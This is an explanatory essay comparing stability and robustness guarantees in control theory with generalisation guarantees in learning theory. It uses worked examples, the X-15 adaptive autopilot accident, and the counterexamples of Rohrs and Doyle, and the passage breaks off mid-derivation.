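# Stability, robustness and performance guarantees for learning algorithms: control theory and learning theory compared

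## What control theory and learning theory each guarantee

Control theory is the study of how to make a system behave as intended by measuring it and acting on the measurements. Standard examples are thermostats, autopilots and the regulators in chemical plants. Statistical learning theory is the study of algorithms that fit a rule to examples, and of the conditions under which that rule also works on new examples. Researchers in both fields start from incomplete knowledge, whether of an aircraft's exact mass or of the distribution that produced the data. The fields overlap in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm improves a controller by trial and error, and in the newer field of learning-based control. But researchers in the two fields prove quite different things about their algorithms, and the difference starts to matter when someone wants to put a learned controller on a machine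 that can crash.

### Stability and how to prove it

Engineers call the system they want to control the *plant*, whether it is a real aircraft or a simulation of one. The *policy*, or *controller*, is the rule that turns measurements into actions. (Reinforcement learning researchers prefer the first word and control theorists the second; they mean the same thing.) Plant and policy connected, so that each action changes the next measurement, form a *closed loop*. A common way to write the plant is

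x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

where x is the state (positions, speeds, temperatures), u is the action and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial for both communities, point out that reinforcement learning researchers usually write a probability distribution over the next state instead. The underlying problem is the same.

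A target state is *stable* if, for any chosen distance, all trajectories that start close enough to the target stay within that distance of it. It is *asymptotically stable* if trajectories that start close enough also converge to it. The set of starting states from which trajectories converge to the target is its *region of attraction*.

The plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) with a = 1.2 is about the simplest that needs control. With no action, any deviation from zero grows by 20% a step and is about six times as large after ten steps. Under the policy u = −k·x, the closed loop becomes x(t+1) = (a − k)·x(t), and the state converges to zero exactly when a − k lies between −1 and 1. Any gain k between 0.2 and 2.2 therefore works from every starting state. Real actuators have limits, which shrink the region of attraction. If u must stay between −1 and 1, then at x = 5 the plant adds 1 per step and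 the actuator can remove at most 1, so no policy can bring the state back to zero from 5 or above.

One can read stability off the equation for a plant this small, but usually not for an aircraft. The standard tool there is a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases along the trajectories of the closed loop. Because V never increases, a trajectory that starts where V equals c can never reach a state where V exceeds c, and a small enough c keeps the state as close to the target as desired. If V strictly decreases away from the target, the state also converges to it. Checking one inequality at each state therefore covers infinitely many trajectories for all time, without computing any of them. Control theorists call such a function a *certificate*, meaning a mathematical object whose checked properties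 prove a claim about the closed loop. Finding one is the hard part because there is no general recipe, and Vernade and colleagues describe thousands of adaptive-control papers over three decades as devoted in large part to constructing Lyapunov functions.

Linear plants with quadratic costs are the happy exception. The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the policy that minimises the sum over all future steps of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the designer chooses the matrices Q and R to trade deviations from the target against effort. With unit weights the scalar plant has cost x² + u² per step. The least achievable future cost from state x then takes the form J(x) = p·x², where p solves the so-called Riccati equation, in this case

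p = 1 + a²p/(1 + p)

For a = 1.2 the positive solution is p ≈ 1.95. The optimal gain is k = a·p/(1 + p) ≈ 0.79, and the closed loop multiplies the state by about 0.41 at each step.

This J is also a Lyapunov function, and the reason takes one line. The best achievable cost from now on equals the cost of this step plus the best achievable cost from the next state. Rearranged,

J(x(t+1)) − J(x(t)) = −(x(t)² + u(t)²)

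The right-hand side is negative everywhere except at the target. For example, from x = 1, J falls from 1.95 to 0.32 after one step. The drop of 1.63 equals the penalty for that step, 1² + 0.79². So a designer who solves for the optimal policy also gets a proof of its stability.

### Guarantees for a whole set of plants

The proof took a to be exactly 1.2. Nobody knows a parameter exactly, and so control theorists state their claims for an *uncertainty set*, a collection of plants or disturbances for which the guarantee has to hold. Fix the gain at 0.79 and let the true a be something else. The loop is stable for every a within 1 of the gain, that is, between about −0.21 and 1.79. The plant can be almost half as large again as the designer believed and the state will still go to zero. (How far a loop's gain or phase may differ from its design value before stability is lost is its *stability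 margin*.)

A gain that stabilizes the system can still perform poorly. At a = 1.7, the same gain has a total cost of 9.1·x², compared with 3.2·x² for a gain designed for the true plant.

Disturbances make the difference clearer. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that combine the two fields, uses *input-to-state stability*, which means that the distance from the target never exceeds the sum of a term that fades with time and a term that depends on the largest disturbance. If the disturbance w stays between −1 and 1, the scalar loop ends up within about 1.7 of zero when a = 1.2 and within about 10.7 when a = 1.7. Both loops have the guarantee, but an engineer would accept only the first.

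LQR also doesn't account for hard limits on the state or the action, but *model predictive control* (MPC) does. At every step, the controller uses a model to plan the sequence of, say, twenty actions that minimizes the objective within those limits. It applies only the first action, then measures the new state and plans again. A short plan can miss what happens after it ends, so stability proofs for MPC usually require either that the plan end in a set of states that a simple controller can handle from then on, or that the horizon be long enough.

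This scheme can also handle errors in the model by treating them as disturbances. For a linear plant with matrices A and B, write Δ_A and Δ_B for the errors in the estimates. Schoellig and colleagues observe that the real plant behaves like the model with an additional disturbance Δ_A·x + Δ_B·u. Known limits on x and u turn a bound on the estimation error into a bound on that disturbance, and the planner tightens its limits to leave room for it. In the scalar example, an error of up to 0.1 in a and a state confined between −5 and 5 give an additional disturbance of at most 0.5. A robust controller therefore needs a numerical bound on the model error, which statistical methods can supply with a qualification.

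### Guarantees over the data

Learning theorists start with a *training sample* of n examples drawn independently from one distribution. An algorithm picks a rule that makes few errors on the sample, but the goal is a low error rate on the whole distribution. A *generalisation bound* limits the gap between the two error rates, with a stated probability.

The simplest such bound follows from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Take n independent losses with the same mean L, each between 0 and 1, and let L̂ be their average on the sample. Then

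P(|L̂ − L| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.0136. If a classifier makes errors on 4% of such a sample, its true error rate is below 5.4% with 95% confidence.

The inequality applies to a rule fixed before anyone looks at the sample, but a learning algorithm chooses its rule because it did well on the sample. A simple fix is to require the bound to hold for all candidate rules at once. If there are M of them, giving each a failure probability of δ/M makes the gap √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)). With a million candidates and the same 10,000 examples, the gap is 0.030, only a little over twice as wide, because it depends on M only through a logarithm. A neural network has infinitely many possible settings,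 so theorists need either subtler measures of how rich the class of rules is or *algorithmic stability*, the property that changing one training example barely changes the output (so far, a separate notion from the stability of a closed loop).

Solving the same formula for the number of examples gives the *sample complexity*, the amount of data needed for a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Reducing the gap to 0.01 for the million candidates takes about 87,500 examples. Halving the gap quadruples the number required, while making δ ten times smaller adds only about 11,500 examples.

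Algorithms that act while they learn can also be judged by their *regret*, the cost they accumulate beyond that of the best policy, chosen with full knowledge of the plant and used from the start. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average excess cost per step goes to zero. For example, if regret after T steps is 100·√T, the average excess is one unit per step over the first 10,000 steps and a tenth of a unit over the first million. Regret includes the cost of exploring, which a bound on the final policy leaves out, but it depends on the policy used for comparison. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, note that the usual comparison is with the LQR policy, which is good on average, and that this comparison does not account for stability margins. A learner can therefore have excellent regret and still end up with a fragile loop.

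### The two forms side by side

A control theory guarantee has the form "for every plant in this set, the closed loop is stable". It involves no probability, so it holds however many times the loop runs, even if an adversary chooses the plant from the set. If the real plant lies outside the set, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the proof gives no estimate of how likely that is.

In learning theory, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the error is at most ε. The data justify this claim, so no one has to choose a set of plants by judgement. However, up to a fraction δ of training runs may produce a bad rule with no outward sign of it. The error is also an average, so a rule with a 1% error rate could still fail every time in some rare situation.

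Worst-case and average-case requirements can appear in the same guarantee, so they don't cleanly separate control theory from learning theory. Tsiamis and colleagues define the sample complexity of learning a plant's parameters by requiring that, for every plant in a class, the probability of an estimation error of ε or more be at most δ. Without the requirement to cover every plant, an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the parameters of one particular plant would count as a perfect learner of that plant.

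### How feedback changes the test data

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples from the distribution on which people will use the rule. This is at least roughly plausible for a program that sorts photographs, since labelling one photograph "cat" doesn't affect the next. In a closed loop, the action changes the next state. Tsiamis and colleagues note that data from control systems are dependent and also affected by the control inputs. The effect of the inputs is a much worse problem than the dependence.

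The scalar plant is enough to show this. With random noise of standard deviation 1 and the optimal gain of 0.79, the states have a standard deviation of about 1.1, and |x| exceeds 4 about once in 3,900 steps. A predictor of energy use or wear, for example, could be fitted to a recording of these states and be wrong whenever |x| exceeds 4. Those errors add less than 0.03 percentage points to its error rate on the recording, so no reasonable validation test will detect them. Switching to a gentler policy with a gain of 0.25, perhaps based on the predictor's output, keeps the loop stable, but the state then shrinks by only 5% a step. Its standard deviation rises to 3.2 and |x| exceeds 4 in about one step out of five, so the predictor's error rate rises above 20%.

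The generalisation bound was true throughout, but it applied only to the distribution of states under the old policy. Collecting ten times as much data under that policy would have tightened the bound but not prevented the failure. Researchers call such a change in distribution *distribution shift*, and control is special because the learner causes the shift by acting on what it has learned. Schoellig and colleagues call it a key challenge for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and the new policy may lead to states and actions that those recordings hardly contain.

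### What a confidence interval adds

Return to the scalar plant and suppose that a is unknown. An engineer can set the state to 1, apply no action, and record the next state, which equals a plus a disturbance. Suppose each disturbance lies between −1 and 1 and has mean zero, and that the engineer repeats the experiment n times, independently. The average of the recordings is an estimate of a. Since the recordings now span a range of 2 instead of 1, Hoeffding's inequality becomes

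P(|estimate − a| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−nε²/2)

With 31 experiments and δ = 0.01, ε is 0.585. If the estimate of a is 1.2, the engineer designs the LQR gain for that value, 0.79, and has a 99% confidence interval for a from 0.615 to 1.785. This interval lies just inside the range from −0.21 to 1.79 in which the gain stabilises the plant. An engineer who switches the loop on only if the interval fits inside the stable range will therefore switch on an unstable loop in at most 1% of repetitions of this procedure.

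The stable range is calculated from the gain without any data, so it cannot show whether the real plant lies within it. The interval can show this, with error probability at most δ, but it does not establish stability without the stable range.

More data improves performance more than stability. At the edge of the first interval, with a = 1.785, the state shrinks by less than 1% per step, and disturbances between −1 and 1 can push it more than 100 units from the target. With 1,060 experiments and the same estimate, the interval narrows to the range from 1.1 to 1.3. Disturbances can then push the state at most about 2 units from the target in the long run, and the cost without disturbances is within 2% of the lowest achievable if a were known exactly.

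Usually a plant can't be reset a thousand times, and the data come from one long recording. Each state then depends on the last, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. Tsiamis and colleagues review the tools that replace it. For the scalar plant without actions, with |a| < 1 and Gaussian noise of variance 1, ordinary least squares achieves accuracy ε with probability 1 − δ once the number of steps exceeds both a start-up period and a constant times (1 − a²)/ε² · log(1/δ). This formula does not cover unstable plants, such as a = 1.2, but the survey lists other bounds that do. Dependence between states is a fairly mild problem on its own, at least for linear plants. The bound scales with ε and δ as it does for independent data, and in a simulation with a 25-dimensional state, Tsiamis and colleagues found that least squares on one trajectory did about as well as on independent samples,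 even when the state had a long memory.

Distribution shift does no harm in this example, because the interval concerns a, which is a property of the plant and does not depend on the policy. Experiments at x = 1 are informative about x = 4, but only because the engineer assumed that the plant is linear everywhere. If the response grows steeper at large x, the interval can be valid near x = 1 and worthless at x = 4, and the engineer cannot detect this from the data at x = 1. I suspect most of the real disagreement between the fields is about how much structure one may assume about a plant in order to extend a guarantee beyond the data.

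### Certificates, benchmarks and what each method offers

Vernade and colleagues trace the different practices of the two fields to the settings in which they developed. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, where an algorithm can fail millions of times without doing any damage, and its researchers came to compare algorithms by convergence speed, sample efficiency and scores on standard benchmarks. Many of them also accepted what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson" in 2019, that general methods with a lot of computing power eventually outperform methods built on human expertise. Control theorists worked for people who owned physical plants. They put stability and safety first, often treated optimality as a luxury, and expected a paper to provide a formal certificate before they counted it as a contribution.

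The tutorial's own experiment combines reinforcement learning with adaptive control. The Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot with six joints, learned to run in about 200,000 steps using soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. When the damping in all six joints was later halved, as lubrication might do, the fixed policy performed drastically worse. The learned policy was then made to choose joint angles instead of torques, and an adaptive controller underneath it adjusted its own gains so that the joints kept responding as they had before the change. The robot ran properly again. Adaptive controllers of this type have stability proofs for linear plants, but this one needed a different update rule to work on the robot, and the tutorial states that the proof no longer holds with that rule. The only evidence for the modified controller is a good benchmark result for one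 simulated robot and one kind of change.

Schoellig and colleagues set out, family by family, what a method needs to know beforehand and what guarantee for the closed loop it can lead to. They offer the entries as representative examples, not a complete list. In somewhat plainer words:

| What the method does | What it needs beforehand | Guarantee for the closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a linear model, or one with fixed basis functions | The linear structure or the basis functions | Robust stability; limits respected in the worst case or with stated probability |
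| Fits a neural-network model of the plant | A network architecture, optionally physical structure | Stability, through bounds on how sharply the network's output can change; input-to-state stability for recurrent models |
| Bayesian linear regression | Basis functions, a prior and a noise model | Limits respected with stated probability, or worst-case bounds; overconfident if the basis functions are wrong |
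| Gaussian processes (a probability distribution over possible plant functions) | A prior mean, a measure of similarity between states, a noise model | Limits respected with stated probability; stability and worst-case safety from confidence regions |
| Computes a feedback gain directly from data | A linear plant, or suitable basis functions | Stability, including robust stability; computable regions of attraction |
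| Predictive control with recorded data in place of a model | A long enough horizon and suitable tuning | Stability, robustness, limits respected |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | A reward function and a definition of states and actions | "None intrinsic" |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | The same, optionally structure in the model | Safety through Lyapunov functions, safety filters and similar additions, or limits on expected violations |
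| Imitates an expert or an MPC controller | The expert | Limits respected despite imitation error, through safety margins or correction of the action |
| Tunes a few parameters of a known controller | The controller's structure | Whatever that structure already provides; safe tuning under constraints |

The methods with stability in the right-hand column also have structure in the middle column (linearity, basis functions, or a bound on how fast a network can vary). Model-free reinforcement learning assumes almost nothing about the plant. This is a large part of its appeal, because it can be used on plants for which nobody has a usable model. It is also why the method lacks a stability guarantee. Without a description of the plant, there is no uncertainty set to quantify over and nothing against which to check a Lyapunov function.

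"Intrinsic" in that entry means that the guarantee comes from the training itself. A policy trained this way may well be stable, and an engineer may be able to prove it afterwards or add a component that overrides dangerous actions, but the training doesn't prove stability. The common deep versions also lack a proof that training will converge. Vernade and colleagues note that the standard update for estimating long-run reward can diverge with neural networks, and that popular algorithms, including soft actor-critic, have no guarantee against this.

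## The X-15's adaptive autopilot and the instability of early adaptive controllers

An *adaptive controller* changes its own gains while it is running. One was flying on a piloted aircraft by 1961, more than a decade before control theorists proved that a broad class of such controllers is stable.

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and released. In a flight of about twelve minutes, it could leave the atmosphere almost entirely. Such a flight is hard to control with fixed gains, because a tail surface that turns the aircraft sharply in dense air has almost no effect in thin air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from practically zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A gain high enough for the highest altitudes could make the aircraft oscillate at low altitude.

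### How the MH-96 set its gains

Minneapolis-Honeywell's autopilot, the MH-96, found its gain by experiment. The pilot's stick movement went through a small circuit, the *model*, whose output was the rotation rate the designers wanted the aircraft to have. The model's time constant was half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The autopilot subtracted the measured rate from the model's, multiplied the difference by a gain and used the result to move the tail surfaces. With a high enough gain, the aircraft followed the model closely, almost regardless of its aerodynamics.

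Actuators lag behind their commands, however, so the loop starts to oscillate above some *critical gain*. The MH-96 raised its gain until a small oscillation appeared, then adjusted the gain to keep the amplitude below a preset level. The designers chose an oscillation frequency above those of the aircraft's natural motions and below those of its structural vibrations. The scheme needed no measurement of airspeed or altitude, and no accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics.

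Only the third of the three X-15s had the MH-96. It flew 65 times with the system, as high as 354,200 feet (108 km). Pilots rated its handling about the same as the two fixed-gain aircraft's, except where the air was thin. During re-entry, the higher gain damped oscillations before the aerodynamic forces built up. With fixed gains, the oscillations could persist into a phase where a pilot trying to stop them might easily make them worse. Only two persistent failures affected the system's performance during those flights, and the pilot noticed just one of them.

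The gain was usually not near its critical value, though. Electrical noise, turbulence and pilot commands all registered as oscillation and lowered the gain. During re-entry, the gain could instead stay at its maximum while the air thickened, because play in the control linkage hid the oscillation until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack.

The worst problem came from the actuators, which could move the tail surfaces at no more than 26 degrees per second. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and NASA describes two flights on which pitch control used up all the available movement and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large low-frequency signals saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation that the gain changer was supposed to measure. The gain changer therefore raised the gain past the critical value, and the oscillation grew until the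 actuators reached their maximum speed, and then sustained itself.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reconstructs the fatal flight from earlier accounts. As Major Michael Adams climbed through 85,000 feet, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls. The aircraft had drifted 15 degrees to the right of its heading by its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, and it then entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, in an inverted dive at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 then began a sustained oscillation that prevented any further recovery, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, killing Adams. The Aviationist's *That Time An X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin At Mach 5* (2017) describes the accident as the only fatal one of the programme.

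The 1971 report attributes the break-up to the saturation problem. Immediately after the spin, demands in one axis left no control in the other, and the aircraft's motions persisted until the loads exceeded its structural limits.

Dydek and his co-authors start their account earlier, with the electrical disturbance. They simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and represented the disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted to about 15 degrees off its heading, departed from its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive, with a sustained oscillation in the gain system. They conclude that the failure moved the aircraft's dynamics too far from those the controller was designed for. But the 80% figure is an assumption, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, whereas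 Adams did recover from his.

Later work at NASA gives more weight to the pilot's situation. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, trace the loss to combined failures of electrical power, flight control and instrumentation, which affected Adams's decisions as well as the aircraft. They also fault the design of the interface between pilot and machine. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the electrical anomaly began in an experiment payload, and the control system contributed to the accident. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the original investigators had also named vertigo as a factor and recommended a heading display in the control room.

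These accounts mostly concern different minutes of the same flight, so they conflict less than they seem to. I find the 1971 explanation the most convincing for the last minute, because the staff had a flight recording of that kind of failure. But it doesn't explain why an experienced pilot let the aircraft turn sideways. Explaining that requires considering the instruments and his vertigo, and a better rule for setting gains might not have changed either of them.

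### A controller with a proof

*Model-reference adaptive control* keeps the idea of a model for the desired response but derives the rule for changing the gains from a Lyapunov function. Vernade and colleagues present the matrix version. A plant with one state is enough to show every step:

dx/dt = a·x + b·u

The constants a and b are unknown, except that b is positive. The designer chooses a *reference model* with the desired response to a command r, for example

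dx_m/dt = −3·x_m + 3·r

and a policy u = h·r − k·x with two adjustable gains. The *matching assumption* is that some pair of gains, k* and h*, would make the plant behave exactly like the model. Here that means a − b·k* = −3 and b·h* = 3. If a = −1 and b = 2, then k* = 1 and h* = 1.5, but the designer doesn't know these values.

Let e = x − x_m be the tracking error. Subtracting the model from the plant and using the matching conditions to eliminate a gives

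de/dt = −3·e − b·(k − k*)·x + b·(h − h*)·r

With the right gains the last two terms vanish and the error dies out. With wrong gains they keep disturbing it. Now take a function that penalises both the tracking error and the errors in the gains, where γ > 0 is an adaptation speed that the designer chooses:

V = e² + (b/γ)·[(k − k*)² + (h − h*)²]

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −6·e² + 2b·(k − k*)·[(dk/dt)/γ − x·e] + 2b·(h − h*)·[(dh/dt)/γ + r·e]

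The designer can't evaluate k − k* or h − h*, but can make the square brackets zero by choosing

dk/dt = γ·x·e and dh/dt = −γ·r·e

This leaves dV/dt = −6·e². Because V never increases, the error and both gains stay bounded. The integral of 6·e² over all time can't exceed the initial V, so e goes to zero for any bounded command. The update law contains neither a nor b, so the proof holds for every positive b and every a, however unstable the plant, whereas a fixed gain works for only a limited range of plants.

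This result also assumes that the plant has exactly one state, a and b are constant, the sensor is exact, nothing else disturbs the plant, and the actuator delivers any u that the policy outputs. Updating at discrete times adds further terms to the change in V, and Vernade and colleagues note that rigorous proofs then typically require small adaptation steps or similar modifications.

### Persistent excitation

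The proof doesn't establish that the gains converge to k* and h*. Suppose r is constant. For a = −1 and b = 2, the gains k = 1 + c and h = 1.5 + c bring x to r for any c above −1.5. With k = 10 and h = 10.5, for example, the loop is dx/dt = −21·x + 21·r, which settles at r, as the model does. Adaptation stops once the error is zero, so the gains can end up at any of these pairs.

The loop can find the right pair of gains only if its signals vary enough to separate the effects of the two gains. The formal condition is called *persistent excitation*. In this example, it requires a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, over every window of length T, the average of (c₁·x + c₂·r)² is at least α for all c₁ and c₂ with c₁² + c₂² = 1. A constant command fails this condition because x − r goes to zero, while a sinusoidal command meets it because x lags behind r.

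Vernade and colleagues consider it an achievement of adaptive control that many controllers track well without this condition. A pilot in level flight doesn't want the autopilot to move the tail back and forth just to learn about the aerodynamics. But without excitation, the data don't determine the gains, and small errors can change them greatly.

### Rohrs' counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had extended the proof to plants with many states where the controller measures only an output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found that all these proofs required the designer to know the plant's *relative degree*, which is roughly the number of integrations between the action and the measured output. The designer could then ensure that a certain part of the loop lagged by at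 most a quarter of a cycle at every frequency, which the stability proofs depended on. Real plants have unmodelled fast dynamics, which add lag.

Their standard example is the plant above, with a = −1 and b = 2, plus a fast part that the designer has ignored. In control engineers' notation, where s stands for differentiation, it is

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The first factor takes about a second to respond. The second factor responds about fifteen times faster and has no effect on a constant signal, so leaving it out seems harmless. It is harmless when k is fixed, because the true loop is stable for every k between −0.5 and about 17, and the design value is 1.

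The two factors together lag by exactly half a cycle at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, so at that frequency the output moves in the opposite direction to the action. Rohrs and his co-authors used, among other commands, r = 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t). The plant's response to the sinusoid is small and reversed, unlike the model's, so the average of r·e is negative and the update law raises h. A larger h enlarges the reversed response, which increases the error and makes h rise faster, although it would have helped in the plant the designer had in mind. The constant part of the command then produces too large an output, which pushes k up too, until the loop goes unstable.

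Disturbances at this frequency are harder to avoid than commands. Suppose the command is constant at 2 and the sensor adds 0.5·sin(16.1t) to the output. The measured output y and the error e now contain the same oscillation, so the product y·e has a positive average and k keeps rising. The other gain rises with it, which keeps the average output close to the target. This slow movement along the line of equivalent gains is called *parameter drift*. With γ = 1, k initially rises by about 0.07 per second. As k approaches its limit, the oscillation grows by a factor of 1/(1 − k/17), which speeds up the drift. Averaging over the oscillation gives an estimate of about 75 seconds before the loop is unstable.

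A fixed controller in the same loop, with the same disturbance, would have run indefinitely with a small ripple in its output. Rohrs and colleagues showed that the adaptation mechanism has infinite gain, meaning that the size of its output relative to its input has no upper bound, so a disturbance of any frequency, even a constant offset, can be dangerous. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence, because every plant has fast dynamics that its model leaves out and "it is futile to try to model unmodeled dynamics".

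The proof of stability was correct, but the real plant was outside its uncertainty set. That set allowed any value of a, but only plants with exactly one state and no disturbance. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), the journal version, appeared with an editor's note that the paper had provoked discussion for years. The journal printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström after it.

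### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is a *dead zone*, which stops adaptation whenever the error is below a threshold. In the example with the sensor disturbance, the oscillation in the error starts with an amplitude of about 0.53, so a threshold of 0.6 stops the drift. But the controller then also fails to adapt to real tracking errors of up to 0.6, on a command of 2, even without a disturbance. The designer also needs to know in advance how large the disturbance can be.

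*Projection* confines each gain to a range chosen beforehand. If k has to stay between 0 and 5, it can't drift to 17. But the controller also can't handle a plant that needs k = 8, so the guarantee no longer covers every a. The designer must know a range that contains the right gain and excludes the dangerous ones, and a fixed robust controller requires much the same knowledge. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, later used a form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose full state is measured.

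*Leakage* adds a constant pull towards zero:

dk/dt = γ·(y·e − σ·k) and dh/dt = γ·(−r·e − σ·h)

By the same averaging estimate, σ = 0.05 holds k near 1.2 in the example, while σ = 0.01 is too weak to stop the drift to instability, so this method also depends on the size of the disturbance. The leak also does harm when there is no disturbance. Under a long constant command, a weak leak moves the gains along the line of equivalent pairs to the pair nearest zero, k = −0.25 and h = 0.25. The output still looks right, but at the next change of command the plant initially responds six times more slowly than the model. If the plant is unstable without control, the leak can pull the gains out of the stable range, and the loop then bursts into oscillation until adaptation brings them back.

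*Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain*, by Nguyen of NASA, compares leakage with a variant that scales the pull by the size of the error, so that the pull fades when tracking is good. Nguyen also warns about the adaptation speed, γ. A large γ helps a damaged aircraft recover quickly, but it can make the gains oscillate rapidly, which excites the dynamics that the model omits.

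### Would a modern controller have saved the X-15?

In the MIT master's thesis *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, Dydek (2007) claims that with a modern adaptive controller "all of the 200 flights, without a single exception" would have been safe. The conference paper of the following year repeats the claim. The controller combines LQR-type gains, designed for several flight conditions, with an adaptive part of the kind derived above. It also corrects the adaptation for the known limits on how far the tail surfaces can move. In the simulation with the 80% failure, it kept the aircraft on its planned path.

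The simulation result is good for one planned trajectory and one failure, but it is much weaker evidence about 200 flights. Most of those flights used the fixed-gain aircraft, and only one flight in the programme was fatal. The test failure was also a loss of control effectiveness, which is how the design represents damage. If the electrical fault did something else, such as corrupting a measurement or an instrument, the simulation doesn't cover it.

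The simulation also omits several details of the real aircraft. It replaces the pilot with a feedback loop on altitude and speed, so it does not model a pilot who misreads a heading or suffers from vertigo. The modern controller uses the angles at which the air meets the aircraft, but the 1971 report describes the indications of those angles as unreliable at high altitude. The description of the simulated actuators includes a limit on how far they move (30 degrees) but not on how fast. The limit on actuator speed caused the saturation on the real aircraft.

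Dydek is careful elsewhere in the thesis. He writes that methods for verifying adaptive systems are missing, and he calculates numerically how much delay and structural flexing his controller can tolerate. In the abstract of a later journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) say only that the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash, which is about as much as the simulations support.

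### An adaptive inner loop under a learned policy

The design that Vernade and colleagues used on the Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot described earlier, shows how much of this theory survives when the plant is far from linear. They treated each joint as a separate second-order linear plant. A low-level controller turned the learned policy's target angle r for the joint into a torque command,

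k_r·r + k_θ·θ + k_v·v

where θ is the joint's angle and v its angular velocity. During training the gains were fixed at 1, −1 and 0. The robot ran as well as it did when the policy chose torques directly. After the damping in the joints was halved, these fixed gains did only slightly better than the pure torque policy, so choosing angles was not enough by itself.

For the adaptive version, they recorded 200,000 steps of normal running and used least squares to fit a linear model of each joint's response. The adaptive controller that got the robot running again used this as its reference model.

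This required several departures from the textbook method. No linear reference model can reproduce the robot's feet hitting the ground, and the accumulated tracking error became large and uninformative. The researchers therefore reset the model to the robot's actual state at every step and adapted to the one-step prediction error, but the proof no longer applied after this change. They set the adaptation step to 10⁻⁷ to avoid instabilities and clamped the gain between −0.3 and 0.3, which is the simplest form of projection. They adapted only k_v because, for a joint that obeys the linear model, a change in damping requires changing only that gain. A heavier leg or a weaker motor would require changing the two gains that this design holds fixed.

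## An optimal controller with no stability margin, by design and by reinforcement learning

A controller with fixed gains can also go unstable when the plant differs from its model. Stability margins measure how much difference the loop tolerates. The *gain margin* is the range of factors that can multiply the loop's gain without destabilising it. The *phase margin* is the largest phase shift that the loop tolerates at every frequency. A delay of τ seconds shifts a signal of frequency ω by ω·τ radians, so even a short delay can destabilise a loop with a small phase margin.

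In continuous time, the LQR policy has generous stability margins for every plant. Suppose that at each frequency the plant's true response is 1 + δ times the modelled one, where δ is a complex number. According to MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), the loop stays stable as long as the real part of δ is at least −0.5. If only the gain is wrong, by a factor m, then δ = m − 1, so the loop is stable for every m from 0.5 upwards. For a pure phase shift φ, the real part of δ is cos φ − 1, which is at least −0.5 for shifts of up to 60 degrees. These margins follow from minimising the quadratic cost, even though the designer never asked for them.

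Discrete-time LQR has no such universal guarantee. The scalar loop from the first section, with a gain of 0.79, is stable only if the true gain is between about 0.25 and 2.8 times the nominal one. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) describes a discrete-time plant whose upper margin vanishes as the penalty on the action goes to zero. In practice, fast sampling mostly removes this difference. Postlethwaite (2000) notes in an emailed answer to an engineer, *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, that the margins approach the continuous-time ones as the sampling rate rises.

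### Doyle's counterexample

LQR needs a measurement of every state. *Linear quadratic Gaussian control* (LQG) is the same problem with noisy, partial measurements. In its solution, a *Kalman filter* estimates the state from a model and the measurements, and the controller applies the LQR gain to the estimate as if it were the true state. This combination minimises the average cost, but whether it also kept the LQR margins was an open question in the 1970s. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG has no guaranteed margins.

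The counterexample has two states, one action and one measurement:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

In matrix form, with semicolons between rows, A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [0; 1] and C = [1 0]. The disturbance w is white noise of intensity σ, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost per unit of time is q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Solving the two Riccati equations gives a regulator gain f and a filter gain d:

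f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The controller, with hats for estimates, is

u = −f·(x̂₁ + x̂₂)

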